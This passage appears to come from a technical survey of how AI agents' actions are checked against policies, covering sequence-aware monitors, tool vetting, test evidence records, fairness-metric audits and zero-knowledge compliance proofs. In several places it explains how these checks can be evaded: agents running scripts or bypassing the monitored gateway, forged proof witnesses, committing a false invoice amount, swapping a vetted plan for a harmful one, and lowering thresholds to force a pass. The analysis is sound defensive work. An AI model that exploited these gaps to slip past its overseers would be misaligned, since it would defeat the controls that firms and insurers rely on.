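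They use the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each step may be harmless, but together they may leak data. Ordinary access control can't distinguish this from an agent that reads the database for one task and sends an unrelated email for another. Removing the agent's permission to send emails would stop the leak but also block legitimate emails. Instructing the agent not to leak data makes a leak less likely but doesn't prevent it.

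The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. It draws a sharper line between access control and policies on paths than the payment example supports, although it acknowledges that some access-control systems take account of earlier actions. An ordinary engine can enforce a limit on daily totals if the gateway supplies the total. Supplying such summaries becomes impractical when a rule depends on details of the path that nobody thought to summarise in advance, such as which file an agent read forty steps earlier.

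### VIGIL's temporal rules

VIGIL gives the monitor a record of the agent's previous tool calls and lets rules refer to the order of events. For instance, a payment above the limit must come after an approval of that same payment:

always: if pay(x) and amount(x) > 10,000, then earlier: approve(x)

The letter *x* stands for one particular payment, so approval of a different payment doesn't count. This is more precise than the yes-or-no input `human_approval`, which doesn't record what the manager approved.

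When an agent proposes a tool call, VIGIL turns the raw record into a list of typed events and fills in the general rule with the actual items involved. It then passes the events and the rule to an SMT solver, which checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. If the conditions conflict, VIGIL blocks the call before it takes effect and identifies the events that caused the conflict.

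Li and colleagues illustrate this with software for a self-driving car. One tool estimates how the camera is moving, and another uses the estimate to pick out moving objects such as pedestrians. The rules require the agent to check the estimate before any other tool uses it. The agent skips this check but does check the format of the final result, which passes. Every call looks normal on its own, and the error is the missing check.

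In tests on 152 labelled runs of real agents, VIGIL found 95.8 per cent of the violations, and 89.6 per cent of its alarms were correct. On a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms, it scored 15.8 points higher than the best competing system. In 216 further runs with skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, it found 34 confirmed violations. The solver is exact, so the errors probably arise when VIGIL translates written rules or turns raw tool calls into events. A firm that wrote its payment rule by hand would avoid some of these errors.

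VIGIL can't block every violation in time. If a rule requires the agent to file a receipt after each payment, the monitor can't detect a missing receipt until the run ends. VIGIL also monitors only tool calls. If the payment agent runs a script that makes twenty transfers, and the transfers don't pass through a monitored tool, VIGIL records one event. The same weakness arises when an agent bypasses the gateway, and a more expressive rule language doesn't fix it.

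### ToolGuardian's test of combinations

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested how much rules about combinations contribute. Their system first decides whether to admit a tool, and later whether an agent may use it for a particular task. They tested the first decision on 16 tools, half of them altered to contain hidden malicious behaviour. With its best settings, the system made the right decision for about 88 per cent of them. This figure and the reported score for detecting malicious tools together imply that it admitted two of the eight malicious tools and refused none of the harmless ones. Adding analysis of the tools' source code exposed more dangerous behaviour but also made the system block more harmless tools.

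For the second decision, Ravindran and Deochake wrote 20 scenarios. Some had a single action, and others had several actions that were plausible separately but unsafe together, such as reading credentials and then contacting an outside service. They implemented the rules as formal logic, as ordinary code with risk scores, and as instructions to a language model. All three versions judged all 20 scenarios correctly. When they removed the rules about combinations of actions and about whether a tool behaves as declared, performance fell substantially.

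The result suggests that rules about single actions can't replace rules about combinations. It doesn't show that combinations are inherently harder to judge than single permissions, since every complete version judged all the combinations correctly. It also doesn't show how many dangerous combinations a real firm would fail to anticipate, because there were only 20 scenarios, all written by the people who wrote the rules.

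### Text that an engine cannot judge

Policy engines work well with amounts, dates and yes-or-no facts, but many of the ways an AI agent can go wrong involve language. An engine can check whether an invoice exceeds 10,000 euros, but not whether its wording is suspicious or whether an email to a supplier is misleading. Someone could reasonably object that an engine therefore enforces the easy rules and leaves the hard ones to the agent.

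A classifier, often itself a language model, could turn the text into structured data by reading each invoice and estimating the probability of fraud. The gateway would add this score to the request, and the policy could require it to be below 0.2. OPA would apply the threshold exactly, but an inaccurate score could still lead to a wrong decision.

Suppose the firm receives 1,000 invoices a month, of which 10 are forged, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of forgeries but also flags 2 per cent of genuine invoices. It would flag 9 forgeries and about 20 genuine invoices, and miss one forgery. More than two-thirds of the flagged invoices would be genuine, but the decision log would not show this, because it would record each refusal as a correct application of the rule. A forger could also add text to an invoice that misleads the classifier. If the classifier fails and returns null, null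 would probably pass the test, because Rego ranks it below 0.2.

A classifier also evaluates only the text it receives. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a filter can detect a social security number in an email but can't detect that the agent wrote the email after reading confidential files.

The damage a classifier's errors can do depends on how the policy uses its score. If the firm uses the score only as an extra reason to refuse a payment, a missed forgery still has to satisfy the rules on recipients and amounts, and a false alarm only delays a genuine payment. If a low score can replace human approval for payments above 10,000 euros, a single classifier error could release any amount to an approved recipient.

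## Linking a control to a running test and its evidence

The catalogue entry for `pay-1` points to a test file, `tests/pay-1-limit.rego`, that nobody has written. The firm could write it in ten minutes, but an auditor would still not know whether anyone had run the test, on which version of the payment software, or what the firm did if the test failed. To show this, the firm has to keep a record that links the control to each run of the test and to any repair that followed.

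### From identifier to repair

Suppose version 5.2 of the payment gateway has a fault and pays without consulting OPA. The next morning's test transfer of 10,001 euros goes through. A simplified record of the run could look like this:

```yaml
control: pay-1
limit: 10000
test: pay-1-refuse-10001
test-version: 3
policy-version: 8c41f2
system: payment-gateway 5.2
run:
  id: run-0417
  time: 2026-10-05T06:00:00Z
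  request:
    amount: 10001
    recipient_approved: true
    human_approval: false
  expected: refuse
result: paid
decision-id: none
finding: not-satisfied
remediation: item-31
```

The control and the test have separate identifiers because one control usually needs several tests. The record includes the limit because `pay-1` means something different in a firm whose limit is 2,000 euros. The version numbers show which software the result applies to. Anyone can use them, along with the request and the expected result, to repeat the test.

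The result is what happened in this run, and the finding is a judgement about the control. One wrong payment is enough for a finding of "not satisfied", but a correct refusal would not be enough for "satisfied", because `pay-1` also covers unapproved recipients and payments with human approval.

The missing decision identifier is probably the most useful detail for the developer. OPA logged no decision, so she should look for the fault in the gateway rather than the policy. The remediation item gives the repair an owner and a deadline, and it should stay open until the same test passes on a repaired version. That pass should go in a new record, because changing `paid` to `refused` in the old one would prevent an auditor from finding out how long the gateway was open.

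### Testing the policy, the deployment and the model

To test the policy alone, the firm gives OPA a request and compares the decision with the right answer. In Rego this is a unit test, a small test of one piece of code:

```rego
package payments_test

import data.payments

test_refuse_10001 if {
    payments.allow == false with input as {
        "amount": 10001,
        "recipient_approved": true,
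        "human_approval": false
    }
}
```

The command `opa test` runs every rule whose name starts with `test_`. It runs without a bank or gateway, so the firm can run it after each edit. The tests would also have passed on the morning of the faulty payment, because nothing was wrong with the policy.

A test of the deployment sends the transfer through the real gateway, perhaps to an account that the firm owns, so that a failure costs nothing. A copy of the gateway would be safer, but it may have different settings. The firm can also try to reach the bank directly with the agent's credentials. This attempt should fail. The firm can then match every payment on the bank statement with a decision in OPA's log. A payment with no matching decision bypassed the policy engine. This check covers all real payments, but it detects a bypass only after the money has left.

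Neither kind of test shows how often the agent *tries* to make a forbidden payment. That requires measuring the model, which gives a rate with some uncertainty. If the agent attempts no forbidden payment in 100 trials, its true rate could still be close to 3 per cent, because an agent with that rate would produce 100 clean trials about 5 per cent of the time. A low rate doesn't show that the gateway works, and a working gateway can mask forbidden attempts that the agent makes every day. The record should state which kind of check it holds, because a dashboard that shows the same green tick for all of them hides the difference.

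### Sixteen properties for AI controls

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues built a system that deals mostly with measurements of data and models. They propose 16 OSCAL properties for attaching such a measurement to a control.

| Purpose | Properties |
|---|---|
| What to measure and compare | `metric_key`, `operator`, `threshold`, `target_type` |
| When and how to check | `lifecycle_phase`, `evaluation_method`, `evaluation_window`, `enforcement_mode` |
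| How serious a failure is | `severity` |
| Why the control exists | `risk_id`, `treatment_id`, `policy_id`, `objective_id` |
| Why the threshold is defensible | `threshold_justification`, `risk_acceptance_criteria`, `stakeholder_consultation_ref` |

The `metric_key` selects one of 104 functions in the software library, and `enforcement_mode` determines whether a failure stops the process, triggers an alert or is only logged. The four identifiers in the "why" row let an auditor trace a failed metric to the related risk and policy.

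The properties about the threshold are the most unusual, and they address the problem of thresholds set without a stated reason. The paper's example justifies a threshold of 0.8 by citing the Four-Fifths Rule, a US employment guideline. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign of discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The property records the source of the number, but someone still has to judge whether a US hiring guideline is suitable for European loans.

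None of the 16 properties identifies the groups to compare. Venturalitica's *Policy Authoring Guide* uses an extra property, `input:dimension`, for this. Software that supported only the 16 would have to read the English description to tell a gender check from an age check. The policy files also put `control-implementations`, a field from OSCAL's component definitions, inside an assessment plan, so NIST's validator would probably reject them. The paper reports schema validation for the evidence the tool generates.

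The system has three layers. The policy layer is the file of controls. The evidence layer runs seven probes while a model trains. They record:

- which library functions the code uses
- fingerprints of the data and the finished model
- a list of software components
- the computing environment
- hardware use
- estimated carbon emissions
- whether the run applied a policy at all

The last probe is useful because a developer can collect evidence but forget to run the checks. The enforcement layer looks up each metric, computes it and compares it with the threshold. It writes an OSCAL observation for each evaluation and a finding for each control. After a failure, it also records a risk and adds an item to the repair plan.

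Cilla Ugarte founded Venturalítica, the company that develops the tool. The other three authors declare no competing interests. The code is open source, so outsiders can check it, but the paper contains no independent test.

### The credit-scoring run

For the first trial, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the German Credit data set, which has 1,000 loans from the 1970s. The policy had five controls.

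| Stage | Control | Result | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Class imbalance | 0.429 | above 0.20 | pass |
| Before training | Gender disparate impact | 0.818 | above 0.80 | pass |
| Before training | Age disparate impact | 0.286 | above 0.50 | fail |
| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | at least 0.70 | pass |
| After training | Gender demographic parity difference | 0.012 | below 0.10 | pass |

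Disparate impact is one group's rate of a favourable outcome divided by another's. Demographic parity difference is the gap between groups in how often the model predicts a favourable outcome.

The age failure produced a risk and one open repair item but did not stop the run, so the age control can't have been in blocking mode. Venturalitica's *Level 1*, a tutorial that uses the same data, describes this control as a ratio for "raw age". If the tool treats every year of age as its own group, a few borrowers can determine the result. For example, the ratio would be 0.286 if two of seven borrowers of one age had good loans and all borrowers of another age did.

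To reduce gender bias, the researchers gave each training example a weight:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

In the data set's usual coding, 31 per cent of borrowers are women and 30 per cent of loans are bad. If gender and loan outcome were unrelated, 9.3 per cent of the examples would be women with bad loans. The actual share is 10.9 per cent, so each of these examples gets a weight of about 0.85, while women with good loans get about 1.08. The paper reports that the gender gap "dropped to 0.012 while accuracy held at 0.795", but gives neither figure for an unweighted model, so a reader can't tell how much the weighting changed either one.

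A smaller problem is that the class imbalance check calculates a different figure from the one in the control's description. Venturalitica's *Full Lifecycle*, a walkthrough that prints the same results for the three checks before training, describes the control as requiring the smaller class to be at least 20 per cent of the data. The data set has 300 bad loans and 700 good ones, so the smaller class is 30 per cent of the data, but the check reports 0.429, which is 300 divided by 700. A data set with 17 per cent bad loans would break the written rule but pass the check, because 17 divided by 83 is 0.205.

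### Two figures for gender

The 0.818 in the table conflicts with the paper's text, which gives "positive rates" of 35.16 per cent for women and 27.68 per cent for men, a ratio of 0.787. The two figures appear to come from the same data, counted in different ways.

*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counts 310 women and 690 men in the data set. At the rates in the text, 109 women and 191 men had the "positive" outcome. That makes 300 people, which matches the number of bad loans. So the "positive" outcome is a loan that went bad, and 0.787 is the men's rate of bad loans divided by the women's. The Four-Fifths Rule concerns favourable outcomes. The rates of good loans are 64.8 per cent for women and 72.3 per cent for men, which gives a ratio of 0.897, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

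That still leaves 0.818. The walkthrough takes gender from a column called Attribute 9, and the data set's documentation at the UCI Machine Learning Repository shows that this column combines sex with marital status. Four of its five categories occur in the data file:

| Category | Loans | Good loans | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, divorced or separated | 50 | 30 | 60.0% |
| Women, divorced, separated or married | 310 | 201 | 64.8% |
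| Men, married or widowed | 92 | 67 | 72.8% |
| Men, single | 548 | 402 | 73.4% |

The lowest share divided by the highest is 0.818. This formula is a reconstruction, since neither the paper nor the walkthrough gives one, but its result matches to three decimal places. If it is right, the gender check compared divorced or separated men with single men, and the women's figure had no effect on the result.

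The labels are wrong too. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, reports "severe errors" in the old coding. Single men share a code with women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from this column, and 0.818, 0.787 and 0.897 don't measure gender. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) found that many fairness studies kept extracting sex from the column years after the correction.

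A fingerprint of the data would not have exposed any of this, because the file was the same each time. The evidence also has to include the groups compared, their sizes, the outcome counted, and the numerator and denominator of each ratio. According to Venturalitica's *API Reference*, each result has seven fields: the control's identifier and description, the metric, the value, the threshold, the operator and whether it passed. A list of the four groups next to 0.818 would have made the error obvious.

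Whether the threshold matches the control's description also depends on the formula for the ratio. In Venturalitica's *Writing Code-First Policy (The Engineer)*, the description of a gender control requires a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, but the rule only checks that the ratio is above 0.80. If the software always divides the lowest rate by the highest, the ratio can't exceed 1, so the upper limit is unnecessary. But if it divides women's rate by men's, a ratio of 1.4 passes the check despite violating the description.

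### The medical-imaging run

For the second trial, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues downloaded a finished model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in whole-body CT scans. Their policy covered three measures: the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, the share of relevant tissue the model finds, and the share of other tissue it correctly leaves out. The tool calculated each measure separately by patients' age and gender, producing 37 evaluation rows, each linked to its control. It also listed 47 software dependencies and the type of graphics processor.

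The paper gives no values, thresholds or verdicts for the 37 rows. The trial therefore shows that the same software can handle a very different kind of model, but not whether that model works equally well for old and young patients. The paper also places the system under area 5(a) of the AI Act's Annex III, which concerns access to public benefits and not medical devices, and OSCAL can be valid even when it links to the wrong paragraph of a law.

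### Orphaned controls

An orphaned control has no working test. This can happen when someone renames `pay-1` to `pay-01` in the catalogue but not in the test, which keeps passing under the old name. A short script can detect this by comparing the control identifiers in the resolved profile with those in last night's test results. Any identifier that appears in only one of them needs attention.

The comparison has to use results, because a test may exist and never run. In Venturalitica's tool, controls with missing inputs "will be silently skipped". For instance, if the developer doesn't supply the model's predictions, the post-training accuracy and fairness checks disappear from the results without an error. A strict mode raises an error instead, and it switches on automatically in the build systems that test software before release. On a developer's own laptop, it stays off unless she changes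 the setting. Counting the results also helps, since five controls should produce five results.

### Tests that always pass

A unit test for the payment rule could contain this line:

```rego
not data.payment.allow
```

The package is called `payments`, so `data.payment.allow` is undefined. The `not` expression is therefore true, and the test passes whatever the policy does. Comparing the decision with `false` avoids this, because the comparison fails if the decision is undefined.

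OPA can also report coverage, the share of the policy's lines evaluated during the tests. Low coverage shows that part of the policy is untested, but high coverage proves little. Suppose a tester checks that the policy permits 500 euros without human approval and 50,000 euros with it, both to approved recipients. These tests exercise every line in both `allow` rules, but neither checks that the policy refuses a payment.

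A better way to judge tests is mutation testing, which means deliberately breaking the rule and checking whether any test fails. The table compares the tester's two payments with four better-chosen ones: 10,000 euros to an approved recipient without human approval (permit), 10,001 euros to the same recipient without human approval (refuse), 500 euros to an unapproved recipient with human approval (refuse), and 50,000 euros to an approved recipient with human approval (permit).

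| Deliberate fault | Two payments | Four payments |
|---|---|---|
| "At most" becomes "less than" | missed | caught |
| The limit becomes 50,000 euros | missed | caught |
| The small-payment rule ignores the recipient | missed | caught |
| The human-approval rule ignores the recipient | missed | caught |
| The human-approval rule ignores the approval | missed | caught |
| The human-approval rule is missing | caught | caught |

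If the policy also contains the `valid_amount` check, someone could delete it from the human-approval rule and all four tests would still pass. A fifth test, with a null amount and a human approval, would catch the deletion. Mutation testing only alters existing code, so it can't reveal that the `valid_amount` check is missing if the programmer never thought to write it.

The same method works for more than policies. To check the deployment test, the firm can disconnect OPA in a copy of the system and confirm that the test fails. To check a model's tests, it can substitute a useless model and see whether they fail. In the German data, a model that approves every applicant is right 70 per cent of the time and treats all groups alike, so on the full data set it would pass both controls that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues apply after training.

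### Stale results

A pass applies only to the versions in the record, so it becomes stale when the policy or gateway changes. Software can compare the recorded versions with those now in use and mark the control "unknown" if they differ. For machine learning, the comparison has to include the data and settings. Nirujan and colleagues describe a design by Shuitenov and others that combines fingerprints of the data, preprocessing scripts, settings and model into one value, which changes if any of those files changes, and stores it on a distributed ledger.

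Measurements of a model can also become outdated when no file has changed, because the incoming data changes. Nirujan and colleagues cite a phishing detector by Reda and others that reported such changes within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. An alarm like this means the old measurement may no longer hold, but someone has to repeat it to find out. Results therefore need an expiry date as well as version numbers.

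The European standards body ETSI has a technical specification on continuous auditing, TS 104 008. In an ordinary conformity assessment, an assessor examines one version of a product and issues a verdict. Continuous auditing repeats automated checks while the system is in use, so the verdict depends on recent results. However, a daily audit of the German data would give the same result, 0.818, every day.

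### Changed thresholds

A broken link is hardest to notice when someone has changed the threshold to get a pass. Venturalitica's tutorial warns engineers that lowering the age threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 "just to make the test 'pass'" bypasses the control. The example is slightly off, because its value of 0.286 would still fail at 0.3, but engineers do face the temptation to lower thresholds this way.

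A programmer might sensibly have the payment agent's policy and its tests both read the limit from the OSCAL profile, so that the number exists in only one place. But if someone then raises the limit from 10,000 to 50,000 euros, the tests will still pass, because they will try 50,001 and the policy will refuse it. At least one test should therefore contain the number 10,001 itself, so that it fails when someone raises the limit and that person has to explain the change. This is a small nuisance when the increase is legitimate. The firm can also require a second person to approve any edit to the profile, and record the old value, the new value and the reason.

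### Checking the links automatically

*Ontological Knowledge Blocks*, by Sharma and Kunkel, proposes a way to check the connections themselves. Their system stores evidence as a graph of linked facts, for example that decision 17 came from model 4 and has a timestamp. People write each obligation as a structured record, and a compiler turns it into a rule in SHACL, a standard language for checking such graphs. The rules can require every decision to have a log entry, an explanation and a link to the model that made it. A similar rule for the payment agent would flag any payment without an attached OPA decision.

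Sharma and Kunkel tried this on a hypothetical AI system that shares computing time between research groups. One rule calculates the disparity between two groups by dividing the difference in their hours by the larger group's hours. If one group gets 100 hours and the other 80, the disparity is 0.2. The rule reports a violation if the disparity is above the declared threshold. If the threshold is missing, the rule reports nothing, much as a Rego condition becomes undefined, so a separate rule requires a threshold.

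The researchers ran 24 checks on seven hand-made sets of evidence, using different selections of rules. A decision without an explanation failed under the rules labelled "EU" and passed under those labelled "US" and "China". The checks found the faults the researchers had planted, and the typical check took 14 to 62 milliseconds. The abstract gives 100.3 milliseconds as the upper limit, but the slowest run in the results took 270.4 milliseconds. Because there were so few cases, all made by the system's designers, the trial mainly shows that the mechanism works.

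Links can also break here without raising an error. Each SHACL rule applies to one type of item, and if a programmer gets the type's name wrong, the rule checks nothing and reports no violations. Sharma and Kunkel recommend an automatic check for such mismatches before deployment. Another precaution is to count the items each rule checked and treat zero as a failure. Neither would detect false evidence, because the AI service produces its own graph and could link to a model it didn't use.

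### How much testing in practice

Few published systems maintain the whole chain from a control to a completed repair. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies selected from 2,590 database records. They found many ways to detect problems or document parts of a system's life cycle, but these methods rarely connected monitoring, the history of the data and model, human responsibility and compliance evidence. Human oversight received relatively little attention. Many studies acknowledged that people should review results, but fewer provided a way to assign that work. An entry such as `item-31` is meant to assign it.

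Selecting the studies took a good deal of judgement. Two reviewers separately decided which full texts qualified, and their agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They settled their differences by discussion, but another team might have chosen a noticeably different set of 44 studies.

The review also recorded which stages of a system's life the audit and compliance studies checked. Thirteen covered deployment and 11 covered monitoring, but only three covered data collection and none covered data labelling. An error like the one in the German gender column enters at those early stages, so every later check runs on data that contains it.

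## Expressing a policy as an arithmetic circuit

The firm writes its own decision logs and test records, so an outsider must trust them or inspect the payments. Suppose an insurer covers losses caused by the payment agent, on condition that every payment follows `pay-1`. The insurer doesn't need to know whom the firm pays or how much, and the firm may prefer not to disclose this. With a zero-knowledge proof, the insurer could check that a payment met the rule without seeing the private data or running the policy engine again. Such a proof requires someone to rewrite the rule as the equations of an arithmetic circuit.

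The firm's bank would gain less from this because it already sees the amount and recipient of every transfer. The insurer could also have an accountant inspect the payments in confidence. That needs no cryptography, but the accountant would probably check only a sample, whereas a proof can accompany every payment.

### Finite fields, constraints and witnesses

The equations use a finite field, in which one can add, subtract and multiply any two elements, and divide by any element except zero. The simplest kind contains the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and replaces each result with its remainder after division by p. With p = 13, 9 + 8 equals 4, because 17 leaves a remainder of 4. Subtracting 1 from 0 gives 12, so 12 acts as −1. One divided by 2 is 7, because 2 × 7 is 14, which leaves a remainder of 1.

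Real proof systems use far larger primes, commonly the 77-digit BN254 prime. In any prime field, "less than" has no natural meaning, because the largest number is also −1. The circuit therefore has to express the condition "at most 10,000 euros" using additions and multiplications.

In cryptography, the equations in a circuit are called constraints. Stephens, Pailoor and Dillig, in *Automated Verification of Consistency in Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits*, describe three programs that work with them. The witness generator carries out the computation and finds a value for every variable, and these values are the witness. The prover uses the witness and the constraints to produce a proof. The verifier receives the proof and the public values, and accepts or rejects the proof without seeing the private values.

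Any witness that satisfies the constraints gives a valid proof, and the verifier can't tell whether it came from the witness generator. A dishonest prover can ignore the firm's code and look for any other values that satisfy the constraints, so only the constraints protect the insurer.

### The payment rule as equations

Let r be 1 if the recipient is approved, h be 1 if a human has given approval, and s be 1 if the amount is within the limit. Each is 0 otherwise. A variable in the field could have any value from 0 to p − 1, so the circuit has to force each of these to be 0 or 1. The equation r(r − 1) = 0 does this for r, because a product in a field is zero only if one of its factors is zero.

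Multiplication expresses "and", since r × h is 1 only if both are 1. For "or", the sum s + h would give 2 when both conditions hold, so the circuit subtracts their product:

permit = r(s + h − sh)

The circuit requires the result to equal 1. For a 500-euro payment to an unapproved recipient with human approval, the result is 0 × (1 + 1 − 1) = 0, so no proof is possible.

The value of s must also depend on the amount, a. The circuit requires s(10,000 − a) to be a 14-bit number, which means a whole number from 0 to 16,383. To show this, the prover supplies 14 more values, b₀ to b₁₃. The circuit forces each to be 0 or 1 and checks that

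b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 8,192b₁₃ = s(10,000 − a)

| Amount in euros | s | s(10,000 − a) | Is it a 14-bit number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,500 | 1 | 1,500 | yes |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 10,001 | 1 | −1, which the field stores as p − 1 | no |
| 10,001 | 0 | 0 | yes |

If the payment is 10,001 euros, the prover has to set s to 0, and the payment then needs human approval. The circuit has 21 equations. Seventeen force r, h, s and the bits to be 0 or 1. The other four calculate sh and s(10,000 − a), add up the bits, and check the permission.

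A prover can set s to 0 for a small payment. That is harmless if the firm only proves that payments were permitted, because the prover would then need an approval that the rule doesn't require. But suppose a supplier complains about an unpaid invoice for 500 euros, and the firm wants to prove that the payment was refused under the rule. With s set to 0 and no human approval, permit would be 0, and the firm could produce a valid proof of refusal for a payment that the rule permits. To prevent this, the circuit could also require (1 − s)(a − 10,001) to be a 32-bit number, which allows s to be 0 only for amounts of at least 10,001 euros.

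### Two ways to get the circuit wrong

If the programmer forgets the equations that tie s to the amount, the witness generator still calculates s correctly, so permitted payments get proofs and forbidden ones don't. A tester who ran all eight rows of the decision table through the witness generator would find nothing wrong. But a dishonest prover could set s to 1 for a payment of 50,000 euros to an approved recipient, without human approval. The permission formula would then give 1 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 1, and the verifier would accept the proof.

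A less obvious fault remains if the programmer ties s to the amount but doesn't restrict the amount itself. When s is 1, the 14-bit check requires 10,000 − a to be between 0 and 16,383, so a can be anything from −6,383 to 10,000, and some negative amounts pass as within the limit.

The effect of a negative amount depends on the payment software. One program might treat −1 as a refund and try to collect a euro from the supplier. In the field, −1 is p − 1, and with the BN254 prime, a program that kept only the last 32 bits of that number would read it as 4,026,531,840 euros.

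Restricting a to 32-bit numbers, for example, fixes this and takes 33 more equations. A 14-bit range would be too small, because no proof could be generated for a payment above 16,383 euros, even with human approval. The 32-bit range still includes zero, which the amount check in the Rego policy rejects.

Ordinary tests rarely find faults like these because the witness generator supplies correct values. To find them, the tester has to bypass the generator and submit false values, such as s = 1 with an amount of 50,000 euros.

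### Gabbay's translation from logic

A compiler could spare programmers from writing such equations by hand. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes writing a policy as a logical formula and translating it into polynomials, which are expressions made of sums and products. Zero means true and any positive number means false, the reverse of the usual convention.

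| Logic | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| x equals y | (x − y)² |
| A and B | A + B |
| A or B | A × B |
| A number lies in a range | 0 if it does, 1 if it doesn't |
| A condition holds for every item | The sum over all items |

No expression in the table can be negative, so a sum is zero only if both parts are zero, which gives "and". A product is zero if either part is zero, which gives "or". The payment rule becomes R + S × H, where each letter is 0 if its condition holds and 1 if it doesn't. A transfer of 10,001 euros to an approved recipient without human approval gives 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the rule blocks it. If the recipient is also unapproved, the result is 2, which also counts as false.

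The translation works for the integers and fractions that Gabbay uses, but it can fail in a finite field. Modulo 13, for example, 2² + 3² = 0, so two false equalities combined with "and" would count as true. Gabbay chose this version because it is easy to explain. He expects practical compilers to use other encodings that keep zero distinct from positive values. The paper doesn't include such a compiler or measure the computing resources needed.

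In his proposal, an agent attaches a certificate to each important action. The certificate contains the proof and identifies the policy, the compiler version, the action, the public data, the approved verification key and the proof system's settings. The receiving system refuses the action if the proof fails.

Gabbay is clear about what a valid certificate does not prove:

- that the policy was a wise choice
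- that the compiler has no bugs
- that the people in charge of the proof system's settings managed them correctly

He adds that mathematics can't show whether the formula reflects the safety, legal or ethical requirements behind it. If someone had written `pay-1` so that human approval overrode everything else, its certificates would be just as valid.

### Tying the proof to a real payment

The values a = 1, r = 1, h = 0 and s = 1 satisfy the payment equations. Anyone can find them, so a proof that *some* private values satisfy the rule is useless to the insurer. The private values must be tied to something the prover can't choose freely.

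Cryptographers usually do this with a commitment, a short public value that fixes a private number without revealing it. For example, the bank could sign a commitment to the amount of each transfer, the finance department could sign the list of approved recipients, and managers could sign their approvals. The circuit would then check that the private values match what each party signed. These checks can easily take more equations than the payment rule itself.

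*The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) proposes proofs of policy compliance as one part of a security system for AI agents. In its example, an agent may handle data only if its clearance, from 1 to 4, is at least as high as the data's classification. The circuit checks that clearance minus classification is at least zero. In a finite field every number is at least zero, so the check always passes unless the circuit also limits the range of the difference. The paper lists circuit overflow as a remaining risk.

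Adapala and Alugubelly simulated Aegis's proof-generation times rather than measuring them. They drew the times from a distribution that they had adjusted, based on published benchmarks, to have a median close to the 2.79 seconds they report. When they varied the latencies by 20 per cent in either direction, the median moved by only about 3 per cent, which is hard to explain if every proof became 20 per cent slower or faster. None of the 20,000 simulated attacks succeeded, but the simulation ran no real proofs and its attackers never changed their methods.

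### A gateway with measured costs

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) builds and times a working system. In the main example, a trading agent has to show a risk agent that a client's order is worth at most 10 million dollars, without disclosing the amount. The trading agent sends a commitment to the amount, from which the verifier can calculate a commitment to the limit minus the amount. The trading agent then proves that both the amount and the difference are non-negative 32-bit numbers. The payment circuit needs the same proof about the amount to rule out negative amounts.

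Gopalakrishna reports that, on a single virtual processor, a 608-byte proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 millisecond to check. His results table gives these figures for one range statement, but the limit check needs two, so it probably takes closer to 12 milliseconds to prove and 2 to check. Either delay would still be negligible for a payment agent.

The gateway issues a new random number for each request, and the proof covers this number and the order's reference, so an agent can't reuse an old proof for another order. The people who set policy must sign each rule. Otherwise, a compromised agent could register a much higher limit and then truthfully prove that it had complied. The system behaved correctly in all eleven adversarial experiments, one of which included 2,000 random forgery attempts. Gopalakrishna describes the forgery test as a sanity check, because the security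 of the proofs depends on established cryptography, not on his tests.

The proofs also expose some information. Anyone who can see how often the trading agent requests a limit check can guess when it is trading. Similarly, the insurer would learn how many payments the firm makes and when.

### Authorised requests and executed requests

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) uses a general arithmetic circuit instead of ready-made range proofs. The prototype is meant to prove that an agent knows the secret key behind its public identifier, that the proof belongs to a particular plan, and that the plan and the agent's private attributes satisfy a policy. The circuit has 531 constraints. On a desktop computer, producing a proof took 352 milliseconds on average, and checking one took 309. Both times include starting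 the software for each run, so they aren't comparable with Gopalakrishna's.

The paper lists a SHA-256 fingerprint of the plan among the constraints. Computing SHA-256 inside a circuit normally takes tens of thousands of constraints, so a circuit with 531 almost certainly leaves that step to other software. If so, the proof does not show that the fingerprint belongs to the plan that passed the policy. An agent could then have a harmless plan checked and attach the fingerprint of a harmful one. This flaw would be similar to the missing link between s and the amount. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge that nobody has independently audited the circuit.

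Even a perfect circuit would not ensure that the agent carries out the approved request. The proof concerns a request that the agent committed to beforehand, and the circuit cannot check what the software does later. Circumstances may also change before the agent acts, for instance if the finance department removes a supplier from the approved list. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest closing this gap with trusted hardware or verifiable receipts, but the prototype includes neither. In the payment example, the gateway could compare the transfer it sends to the bank with the one in the proof, but the insurer would then have to trust the gateway.

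### The source-integrity gap

Suppose a supplier's invoice is for 80,000 euros, but the agent commits to 8,000. The proof that 8,000 is within the limit is still valid, because a proof applies to the committed value, which may differ from the one in the firm's records. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap.

His preferred remedy is to run the prover beside the database that holds the value and have the database sign the commitment, so the agent never handles the value. A further safeguard uses an enclave, a protected area of a processor that can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the program running inside it. In Gopalakrishna's design, the attestation contains a fingerprint of the commitment, and the proof depends on a fingerprint of the attestation, so nobody can replace one without invalidating the other.

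So far he has tested this only with a mock attestation authority whose secret anyone can work out. He points out that the test shows the steps work together but provides no security. Real hardware would establish which program produced the commitment, but not whether the program received the right data, because data usually enters an enclave through an ordinary computer that an attacker might control. The enclave would also need its own encrypted connection to the database.

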